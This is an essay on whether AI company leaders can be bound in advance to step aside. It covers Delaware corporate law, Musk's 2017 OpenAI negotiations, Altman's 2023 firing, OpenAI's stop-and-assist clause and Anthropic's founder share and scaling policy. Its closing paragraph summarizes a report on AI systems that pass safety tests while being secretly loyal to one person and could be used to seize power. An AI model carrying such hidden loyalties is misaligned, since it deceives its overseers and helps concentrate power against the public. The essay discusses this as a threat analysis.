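Expiry also removes only the founder's votes. To remove the founder from the job, the other shareholders must still elect new directors, who must then decide to dismiss the founder. Before the trigger occurs, a founder with 71% of the votes may be able to amend the charter, with the board's help, to remove the expiry. Other shareholders can prevent this if the charter gives them a separate vote on such a change.

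### Contracts that tie a board's hands

An investor might ask the company itself to promise that its board will dismiss the chief executive if a trigger occurs. The obstacle is section 141(a), which makes the board responsible for managing the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. Delaware courts have struck down agreements that substantially prevent directors from using their own best judgment.

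Ken Moelis, the founder, chief executive and chairman of the investment bank Moelis & Company, tested that limit with an agreement he and the company signed the day before its shares began trading publicly. The agreement required the board to get his written consent before taking 18 kinds of action. It also helped him keep a majority of his own choices on the board, even if he held less than half the votes.

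In February 2024, the Court of Chancery held much of the agreement invalid in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (Laster, 2024). Vice Chancellor Laster wrote that with the consent requirements in place, the board was "not really a board". Moelis could still propose candidates, but the board did not have to recommend them or appoint them to vacancies. Laster noted that Moelis could have got most of what he wanted through the charter, where shareholders would find it among the company's basic rules.

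Another founder with similar powers agreed to limit them after a lawsuit began. According to a Delaware court opinion, he promised to consent to any action that needed his approval if all eight independent directors found it in the company's best interests. This was a precommitment because other people would decide when he had to give way. But he could keep his veto if even one of the eight sided with him.

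Delaware's legislature responded to the Moelis ruling within months by passing *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), which added section 122(18), effective that August. The section lets a company make contracts with current or prospective shareholders that restrict what the company does, require someone's consent, or promise that its board will take a particular action. The company must receive something in return, and the contract cannot include anything that would be unlawful in a charter.

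In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling without deciding whether the agreement had been valid under the old law. It held that the shareholder had sued too late, nine years after the agreement was signed (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*, 2026). The delay mattered because the court considered the terms voidable, which meant they could survive if nobody challenged them in time. Had they been void, they would have had no effect no matter how much time had passed. The test for whether a term is void or voidable is whether the company could have achieved the same result by any lawful means (O'Connell and Lagoumis, *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund*, 2026). The Court of Chancery was still addressing the consequences that June, in an opinion of more than 100 pages described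 in LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive* (2026).

Section 122(18) makes it easier for a company to promise to remove its leader, but it does little to make the board keep the promise. For example, an AI company might agree, in return for a $1 billion investment, that its board will replace the chief executive if an outside auditor finds that the executive concealed a serious accident. If the auditor does find this, the board might still refuse to act.

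The investor can sue the company but cannot use section 122(18) to penalize the directors. According to the official explanation of the law, directors keep their fiduciary duties when deciding whether to perform or break a contract, and any approval that company law requires is still necessary. A court might therefore be more willing to award money than to order the board to dismiss someone. The company would pay, so its shareholders, including the investor who sued, would bear the cost. The earlier model requires L to be a loss to the leader, but here the leader might lose almost nothing.

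### What a court could enforce

A founder who is both a director and the chief executive might sign a promise to leave both posts if an independent panel finds that the founder misled the board.

The promise to leave the board is easier to enforce. If the letter takes effect on the panel's finding and doesn't require acceptance, the Court of Chancery could declare the seat vacant even if every other director objected. But the founder could probably withdraw the letter before the panel reached its finding.

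Tying the resignation to a lost election would let the founder make it irrevocable. A founder who holds 71% of the votes could win any ordinary majority vote, so the letter could instead require a majority of the votes cast by other shareholders. Section 141(b) refers to "a specified vote" without limiting what a letter can specify, so this wording seems to be allowed, though a founder who lost might well challenge it. Shareholders would also have to wait for the next election, and they would judge the founder's conduct themselves instead of applying the panel's finding.

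A founder's promise to leave the job of chief executive depends on the board's willingness to act on it. A court could enforce a separate agreement that the founder forfeits money or shares by staying, if its terms were otherwise lawful, but the founder could accept that loss and keep the job.

A provision in the company's charter would be stronger. Section 141(a) allows a charter to give some of the board's powers to other people, so the charter could authorize an outside body to dismiss the chief executive after the panel's finding. A court could then uphold the dismissal without asking whether the board agreed. The charter would also have to require the outside body's consent to any amendment of the provision. Otherwise, a founder with enough votes and a friendly board could repeal it before the panel reported.

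## OpenAI's promises to give up control

In 2017 the founders of OpenAI argued over whether one of them would give up control of a for-profit company they were planning to form. OpenAI, which now makes ChatGPT, was then a small nonprofit laboratory. Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others had launched it in December 2015 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit. By AGI they meant highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. By the summer of 2017 they had concluded that donations would not buy enough computing power, and they began negotiating over the for-profit company.

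### Musk's offer of temporary control

Much of the evidence comes from the founders' emails. OpenAI (2024) published the main exchange while Musk was suing the company. OpenAI chose what to include, but it quoted the emails at length, including some that Musk wrote.

On September 13, 2017, Musk proposed a board on which he would choose four directors and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". New investors and independent directors would bring the board to 12 members, or more likely 16. With 16 members, his share of the votes would fall from four-sevenths to a quarter.

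The same email gave Musk a way to prevent this. A new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so on a board of seven any two could block a newcomer. Musk's appointees could have kept the board at seven for as long as he liked. Brockman and Sutskever could also have blocked newcomers, but that would only have prolonged his control. He proposed no end date for his extra seats. He may not have noticed the problem, since he wrote that he was very tired and that sensible boards hardly ever split over an important vote.

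Musk also wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares. He could fairly argue that his stake would shrink, because the company needed billions of dollars. If he had owned 55% and the company had then sold new shares equal to a quarter of the enlarged total, his stake would have fallen to about 41%. But his four seats were tied to the first round of investment, in which he would hold a large majority, and did not depend on his percentage of the whole company.

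A week later, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake in nearly agreeing. Musk had told them he did not want to control AGI, but they feared that as the company got closer to building it, he would keep absolute control "despite current intent to the contrary". They cited his behavior in the negotiation, where he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he also told them he hated the job.

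They could believe what Musk said about his intentions in 2017 and still doubt what he would want in 2027. To guard against this time-inconsistency, they chose a structure in which nobody could become a dictator. They also offered to make themselves easy to fire.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. "Discussions are over," he wrote. He left the board in February 2018.

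### The two accounts in court

Musk and Altman both described these talks under oath in the spring of 2026, after Musk had accused Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's mission. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. Altman also testified that when the others asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk replied that maybe he should pass it to his children. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told the court he believed Musk had wanted long-term control and would have got it.

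Musk said the arrangement was always going to be temporary. He thought it made sense to have control at first because he was providing almost all the money, and he said he would have lost it as other investors joined, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders*. He pointed to Tesla, where he began with a majority and now holds around 15%, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial*. He also thought his co-founders had gone back on their agreement and really wanted as many shares as possible for themselves, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

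The Tesla example supports Musk on shares but not on control, because he was still running Tesla when he gave it. If Altman's account is accurate, Musk's refusal to sign hurts his case more, since a founder who really expects to lose control within a few years gives up very little by agreeing to a date. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) recounts that Musk said he needed full control because he had been burned before by not having it, so he might have feared that his partners would take his money and then push him out. But a date several years away could have protected him against that.

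The trial did not settle which account was right. On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing, and did not rule on the merits (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). The jury was advisory, and the judge accepted its verdict (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk vowed to appeal. Even a ruling on the merits might not have addressed what he would have done with four seats, because his claims concerned the nonprofit's mission.

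### Altman and the board that could fire him

In June 2023 Emily Chang, a Bloomberg journalist, asked Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, why people should trust him. He answered that no one person should be trusted with this. He said that the board could fire him and that he thought this was important. He added that he had no super-voting shares and did not want any.

Altman pointed to the board's power to remove him for any reason it found sufficient, rather than promising to resign under a stated condition. On paper, that power was a much stronger check than a term-limit pledge, because he could not cancel it by changing his mind.

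The board's legal position was about as strong as a board's can be. OpenAI had created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit controlled it, and the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, so no shareholder could vote them out. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Four of the six directors were enough to dismiss the chief executive. The directors were Altman; Brockman; Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

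Those four fired Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. In Brockman's account, quoted by Fortune (2023), Sutskever texted Altman the night before, asking to talk at noon on Friday. Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him that he was being fired and that the news would be public very soon. The board announced that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, and gave no examples. It also removed Brockman as chair, and he quit the company that day.

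The directors could remove Altman without anyone's permission, but they still relied on employees to keep working and investors to keep funding the company. Over the weekend, Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return. By Monday Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Money was probably a motive as well as loyalty, because employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the deal looked unlikely to go ahead without Altman.

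Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and former Treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Sutskever left OpenAI the following May.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but kept the full report private. According to the summary, the lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. They attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety or the company's finances. They noted that the directors had moved quickly, without warning major stakeholders, completing an inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. Altman rejoined the board when the review ended.

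### A failed safeguard or a badly used one

On one reading, November 2023 showed that the safeguard did not work. In 2026, former directors testified that they had removed Altman over a pattern of behavior involving his honesty, his candor and his resistance to their oversight. A chief executive's honesty with the board is the board's business, and the directors used a power that Altman had told the public they had. Within a week he had his job back, and three of the four directors who removed him had lost their seats. Future directors would know that the same could happen to them if they tried to remove him.

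On the other reading, the power was real and four people used it badly. They gave the staff nothing by which to judge the decision, surprised the investor whose money and computers the company depended on, and had no permanent successor ready. They also had time to prepare. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg. Mira Murati, the technology chief whom the board made interim chief executive, signed the staff letter, but she said in video testimony that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. If the directors had published a detailed account backed by named executives, some of the 700 might not have signed.

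The second reading explains why the board lost so quickly, but it is less convincing as a defense of the safeguard. Directors who think a chief executive is withholding information will struggle to assemble a complete case, and if they warn him, he can start organizing. The employees' shares would also have depended on Altman however well the board had explained itself. A better prepared board might have won, but it would have needed the support of the staff and Microsoft, and Altman had mentioned neither in June. His statement was legally accurate but a poor guide to what would happen, though he may not have known that.

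In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman disagreed with Musk's claim that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They argued that a company on track to build AGI would be much more important than any individual. They were probably right about one person leaving, but in November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave at once, with a single employer ready to hire them all, and the company could not have survived that.

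Altman did not break his word either. He had said the board could fire him, and it did, but he had never promised not to return. A president who steps aside under Section 3 of the Twenty-fifth Amendment can also return, but Altman needed the help of several hundred colleagues and a large investor. A stronger commitment would have also covered the weeks after a dismissal, for example by barring him from recruiting OpenAI's staff for a year. California law makes most agreements of that kind hard to enforce against employees, so he would probably have had to put money at risk instead.

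### Who can remove the chief executive now

In October 2025, OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original plan, describes the new rules for removing directors. Only the nonprofit can appoint the company's directors, but shareholders can now dismiss them as well as the nonprofit. Shareholders need a two-thirds vote to do so and can remove no more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

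Investors, who in 2023 had to rely on pressure, now have a vote. The nonprofit would find it awkward to act against the company's board, because the two boards had the same members except for Zico Kolter, who sits only on the nonprofit's board and chairs its safety and security committee. The agreements required a second such director within a year, but after ten months OpenAI had not named one, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

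Kolter's committee has the narrower power to halt the release of a model. Kolter testified at the Musk trial that it had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance. The requests went more smoothly than the attempt to remove Altman, perhaps because delaying a product doesn't threaten anyone's job.

### The stop-and-assist clause

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, the whole organization would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." OpenAI was concerned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for adequate safety precautions. It planned to work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

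OpenAI still cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

Under the charter, nobody is responsible for estimating a rival's chances of success or deciding whether the rival is safety-conscious enough to help. The two-year figure is only an example of a possible trigger. Because the details are left to later agreements, OpenAI would have to negotiate the terms of its withdrawal with the competitor that was beating it. It could draw out those negotiations for a long time without ever refusing to withdraw.

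Even precise forecasts would leave room for argument. Suppose a panel gives a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and gives OpenAI 55%. The rival has passed the example threshold, but OpenAI can argue that the rival has not come close *before* it has, since both are close. OpenAI could not argue this if the panel gave it only a 10% chance. The clause therefore applies most clearly when OpenAI is far behind and has least to lose by stopping. OpenAI can most easily justify continuing in a close race, which is the situation the drafters were worried about.

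OpenAI also has more to lose by stepping aside than it did in 2018. Investors valued it at $852 billion at the time of the Musk trial, and winning should be worth the most in the last two years before AGI, which is when the clause would require the company to stop competing. The only penalty for continuing to compete is still embarrassment.

By March 2026 some people were arguing that the trigger had already been met. Anyone making that case has to show that AGI is more likely than not within two years, that a particular rival is ahead, and that this rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious. Many people in the industry would now grant the first claim. The second is harder to establish because the leading companies overtake one another every few months. The obvious candidate for the third is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded over safety concerns, but OpenAI could reply that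 Anthropic has since changed its own safety policy. Such replies might be reasonable, but OpenAI itself would be deciding whether they were.

### A trigger with money behind it

OpenAI once had another promise that depended on AGI, which it treated quite differently. Under its contract with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the terms in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The parties began with the charter's loose definition of AGI. By 2023, according to documents The Information later reported, they had agreed that AGI meant systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 they added an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

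Microsoft stood to lose a lot of money if OpenAI declared AGI too early, so it had good reason to insist on a measurable trigger and an outside judge. No one with comparable leverage backed the stop-and-assist clause, because the charter's duty is to humanity, which has no legal representative to enforce it.

But Microsoft could also release OpenAI from the promise. In April 2026, six months after the AGI clause gained its panel, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms under which payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the clause was no longer in effect.

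### Whether the clause still stands

On April 26, 2026, the day before that announcement, OpenAI published a new statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which listed five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The stop-and-assist clause was not among them. OpenAI did say it expected to sometimes need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but companies can do that while still competing.

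Altman did not announce that the new principles replaced the charter, which was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 with the clause in it. Willison found that the charter's text had not changed since at least March 2019. One commentary, *Their principles*, therefore goes too far in concluding that the clause was gone. But Altman did not explain why the new principles omit the clause, although he promised in the same document to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. In June, the company's policy agenda described its work as guided by the five principles (OpenAI, 2026).

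The attorneys general gave the charter some legal weight by requiring the new corporation to adopt it as the principles it will use to carry out its mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called this one of the key concessions they had won. If OpenAI formally abandoned the charter, either attorney general could object that it had broken the agreement. However, Not For Private Gain points out that the clause does not legally bind the company because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

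An attorney general who wanted to enforce the clause would have trouble with its wording before reaching that problem. OpenAI promised to negotiate, at an unspecified time, with a rival whose merits OpenAI assesses, so a violation would be very hard to prove, though it would be simple to prove that OpenAI had deleted the charter. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain made the more modest request that OpenAI use its first annual report on its mission to confirm that it remains committed to the clause and to describe any preparations it has made to carry it out. Even a short answer naming the safety and security committee as the decision-maker would improve on the 2018 text.

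OpenAI's leaders have also begun to make an argument that weakens the case for the clause. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that, from a commercial perspective, competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. If so, it would be dangerous for the second-placed company to hand its researchers and computers to the first. The charter also commits OpenAI to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". A future chief executive who did not want to stop and assist could therefore quote the charter to justify continuing to compete.

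## Anthropic's founder share and conditional safety promises

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, has a rule in its charter that will eventually end its founders' control of shareholder votes. OpenAI left the trigger of its stop-and-assist clause to later negotiations, but Anthropic's rule has a fixed numerical trigger. The seven founders lose their special share once the number remaining has been below three for 90 days, and nobody has to deliver a letter or accept a resignation. But the rule applies only after most of the founders have left, regardless of their conduct while there.

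When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it divided control between two unusual shares.

### Two shares with different votes

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, holds the only Class T share. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share generally lets the trust elect and remove most of the directors. The Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders, holds the only Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. Neither share gives its holder any of the profits.

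The trust and the founders can both have a majority because they vote on different things. The trust fills four of the board's seven seats, one of which needs an additional approval (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The general vote fills the other three, and the founders can win it without anyone else's support.

Members of the public buy Class A shares, which carry the remaining 49.9% of the vote. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic warned these buyers that they generally cannot affect the result of a shareholder vote. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their Class N shares have no general vote.

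When Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it committed to giving the trustees the right to elect a majority of the board in stages. They could at first elect one of five directors, and that number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company reached certain fundraising milestones, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors. Elon Musk's 2017 offer to OpenAI's founders had no such timetable.

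The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. Four of the five seats were filled at the time of the share sale. The chair is Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the members include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. The board's nominating committee receives notice before a new trustee joins. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The notice does not give the committee a veto, but it gives her time to object.

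### What changes as the founders leave

A majority of the continuing founders decides how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot agree, its votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Suppose four founders remain and divide two against two over a merger, while 60% of Class A votes favor it. The Class F votes then also split 60 to 40, and the merger passes.

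Suppose each founder has one vote in the Founder LLC, and one founder leaves every two years on March 1, starting in 2028.

| Date | Founders remaining | Founders needed to direct the share | Share of the general vote it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 7 | 4 | 50.1% |
| March 2028 | 6 | 4 | 50.1% |
| March 2030 | 5 | 3 | 50.1% |
| March 2032 | 4 | 3 | 50.1% |
| March 2034 | 3 | 2 | 50.1% |
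| March 2036 | 2 | 2 | 50.1%, for 90 more days |
| End of May 2036 | 2 | None | The share has ended |

The founders' voting power stays at 50.1% but passes to fewer and fewer people, so by 2034 any two founders who agree can outvote every other shareholder. A founder who resigns in protest therefore tends to strengthen the colleagues they are protesting against, unless they are the fifth to leave.

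When the share ends, the Class A holders elect the three directors whom the founders used to choose. The founders can still vote any Class A shares they own. Lichtenberg puts these at about 240 million each, and each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If all seven did so, they would together have about 336 million shares left, or roughly 2% of the company.

Public shareholders would still not control Anthropic. The trust would keep filling four board seats, and its share has no expiry date. KSL reports that the board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so shareholders could replace only some directors each year and would normally need good cause to remove one early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

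The founders would have trouble cancelling the expiry by themselves. Under ordinary Delaware law, amending a company's charter takes both a board resolution and a shareholder vote. The founders can win the general shareholder vote, but they choose only three directors, so they would also need support from at least one of the four directors the trust chooses. This makes the expiry a firmer advance commitment than a founder with a friendly board can make.

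### What counts as leaving

It is unclear which events end a founder's membership, or whether the founders can expel one of their own. Death presumably ends it, but someone would have to judge incapacity. If founders can stay in the Founder LLC after retiring from Anthropic, all seven could keep voting for decades after they leave the company.

Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since the beginning and people often call him a co-founder, but he has no say over the Class F share. In a footnote to the filing, Anthropic wrote that he was neither a member of the Founder LLC nor a "Continuing Founder" (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). The company would probably not need both terms if they always meant the same thing, so a founder may be able to lose one status and keep the other.

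The seven founders can also confidentially name successors in ranked order. If a successor counted toward the minimum of three, the share could continue after all its original holders were gone. Lichtenberg describes the minimum as three of the seven founders, which suggests that successors do not count. A successor might still vote in a founder's place while the share lasts, and outsiders cannot find out in advance who that would be.

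Even if the founders can expel a colleague for misconduct, the share's expiry depends on how many founders have left, regardless of why. Suppose an investigation finds that one founder hid a serious accident from the board. If the rules allow it, the other six could expel that founder, and they would still control 50.1% of the vote. They could also keep their colleague, and the share would continue unchanged.

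### Who could dismiss the chief executive

Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can lose his job without any change in the Class F share. Under the usual rules, four of the seven directors can dismiss a chief executive, and the trust elects four. If those directors refused, the trustees could replace them with others who might agree. The founders and the public would have no vote in either decision.

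However, if the three directors elected by the general vote backed Amodei, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against him to dismiss him. In early October 2026, one of the trust's seats was empty, leaving it with three directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) adds that the chief executive could break a tied vote under the charter then in force. If the board had split three to three over his dismissal, Amodei might have claimed the deciding vote, although a court would probably have scrutinized his use of it. An empty seat could matter just as much under the new charter if the tie-break rule survived.

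Amodei could also stay on the board after losing his job, because the founders could elect him to one of their three seats. He would keep his say over the Class F share unless leaving the job ended his membership of the Founder LLC. If it did, the trust's directors could bring about the expiry themselves by dismissing five founders from their jobs.

In 2023, OpenAI's directors also had enough votes to dismiss a chief executive. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls their defeat and asks who at Anthropic can refuse when safety and commercial interests conflict. Legally, the trust's four directors can. But they would face the same kinds of pressure from staff and investors as OpenAI's board did, as well as opponents holding 50.1% of the general vote. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they would have to rely on those four directors to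 withstand the pressure.

### Ways around the trust

All Anthropic employees except the co-founders are eligible for Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together.

This could be a useful check on trustees who behaved badly, since nobody outside the trust elects them. But it would help the founders most in a dispute like OpenAI's, where the staff sided with the chief executive. The trust's safety therefore depends heavily on how large a majority of employees the founders would need.

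Outside shareholders appear to have lost a way to override the trust. In late 2025, holders of 85% of the voting stock could do so, as could certain majorities of founders and investors acting together. By October 2026, loops found no provision in the company's certificate that let shareholders override the trust. They could convert the trust's Class T share into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. loops presumes that the separate trust agreement lets some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust, but that agreement is not public, so investors cannot check how secure the trust's position is.

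### The argument for founder control

Anthropic explains in its filing, quoted by KSL, that the co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". According to people familiar with the plan, cited in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, a more practical reason was to help protect the founders from shareholder pressure.

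The trust could not have provided all of this protection. It chooses most of the directors but has no vote on general shareholder matters, such as a proposal to spend less on safety. Without the Class F share, investors could have won those votes and filled three board seats. The founders sought this power openly. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* describes the company asking its shareholders to approve the plan, and the filing set out the terms for anyone thinking of buying shares in November.

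But the argument depends on the founders continuing to deserve the trust. Anthropic also listed a culture that promotes "a low-ego, truth-seeking environment" among its main advantages, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. That may describe the company accurately today, but the Class F share has no provision for founders who stay but change, the risk that led Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman to refuse Musk's terms.

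*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a paper by Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and doctoral candidate Idan Reiter, assessed the trust before the public knew about the founders' share. Reporting on the paper, Fortune (2026) counted only three companies that had ever let guardians of a mission override investors in a for-profit business. Anthropic was one of them. Of the other two, one had failed spectacularly and the other had already been through one severe crisis.

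The title refers to an arrangement made when Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. Unilever agreed that an independent board would protect the brand's social mission while Unilever ran the business. The two sides went to court over the brand's political positions, and Ben & Jerry's later accused Unilever of dismissing its chief executive for supporting them. The comparison is a warning about splitting control of a company's mission and its money between two groups when neither can remove the other.

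Three companies are very few to generalize from, and Anthropic's trust has more power than the Ben & Jerry's board had, because the directors it elects can dismiss the chief executive. Fried and Reiter wrote about guardians who override investors, but Anthropic's investors now have little voting power. Because of the founders' share, the trust's opponents in a serious dispute are more likely to be the founders, who know the company far better than the trustees do.

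### The 2023 promise to pause

Anthropic has made another kind of conditional promise, about what it will do if its models become too dangerous. Specialists call this an if-then commitment, meaning that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer will either have certain safeguards in place or stop. A developer can make such a promise years before the danger exists, when keeping it requires no sacrifice.

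Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how much harm they might do and set stricter safeguards for each higher level. One level covered models that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if it became able to build more capable models before it had the matching safeguards. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to set their own risk thresholds and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

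Under Anthropic's policy, its own staff designed the tests and judged the results, and its board could amend the policy after consulting the trust. Nobody outside the company could order a pause or demand compensation if the company failed to pause.

The policy did affect Anthropic's decisions. In May 2025 the company applied stricter safeguards to its new model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help with biological weapons. About a week earlier, however, it had narrowed one of the security requirements, so that the safeguards no longer had to stop some employees with access to the relevant systems from stealing the model. The change may have been sensible, since insiders are very hard to stop, but Anthropic was able to ease a condition just before it had to meet it, without needing any outsider's agreement.

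A 2024 revision had also added an exception under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. The rationale was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger.

### What replaced it in February 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause. The new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself will publish safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks, with outside review in some cases. It will consider delaying development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The strictest safeguards became recommendations for all developers.

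Jared Kaplan, one of the seven founders, told Time that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. The company also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had not passed the rules it had hoped its example would encourage. It added that some of the safeguards it had planned for later levels, such as protecting models from theft by hostile states, were probably more than any company could achieve alone.

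A developer that pauses alone might achieve little and lose its influence if less careful companies build the same systems a few months later. Critics can answer that competition was already the obvious obstacle to a pause in 2023, and that the promise mattered only because Anthropic said it would pause anyway. Employees and customers who chose the company partly because of that promise cannot undo that choice.

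Chris Painter of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, told Time that he found the change understandable but had a different worry. Without a fixed threshold to act as a tripwire, he thought, danger could build up gradually without ever reaching a point where everyone agrees to stop.

*The Filing*, on the blog thesythesis.ai, offered a harsher explanation, arguing that the Pentagon had captured Anthropic's mission before Wall Street could. The policy did change in the same week that the Defense Department was pressing Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use. But Anthropic refused those demands that week, at considerable risk to its business, so it is unlikely to have given up the pause to please the Pentagon.

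The new test for a delay also requires two judgments from Anthropic's leaders, and either one can excuse them from delaying. In a close race, they can reasonably say that they are not ahead. The policy therefore calls for a delay mainly when the company is clearly ahead and has the least to lose by waiting. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause has a similar weakness.

By the time of the share sale, Anthropic was asking for restraint that would also bind its competitors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as committing Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company, but requiring any deliberate slowdown in AI development to cover the whole industry. He also notes that Anthropic called using AI to build better AI central to its business and told investors it would lose to rivals if it failed to do so.

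## Could the head of an AI company be bound in advance to step aside?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a rule that removes its chief executive for a stated kind of conduct. The founders' share at Anthropic expires only when enough founders have left, and OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause applies to the company as a whole. No head of a frontier AI company appears to have publicly signed a conditional resignation.

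At least one head of an AI company has described the danger that such a commitment would address. In January 2026 Dario Amodei listed AI companies themselves as a tier of risk, though he admitted it was "somewhat awkward to say this as the CEO of an AI company". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he said that these companies control large data centers, know best how to use frontier models, and may be able to influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

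Amodei has also made a conditional promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But the condition is a change in what Anthropic's leaders believe, which only they can report, and the promise covers the company's work, not his job.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, explains how a leader could misuse such systems. People who seize a country have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can be stopped if enough of those people refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this check. A head of state could replace human staff with obedient machines. The head of an AI company could build systems that pass safety tests but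 are secretly loyal to one person and later act for that person. Or a few insiders could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them for hacking, persuasion and planning.

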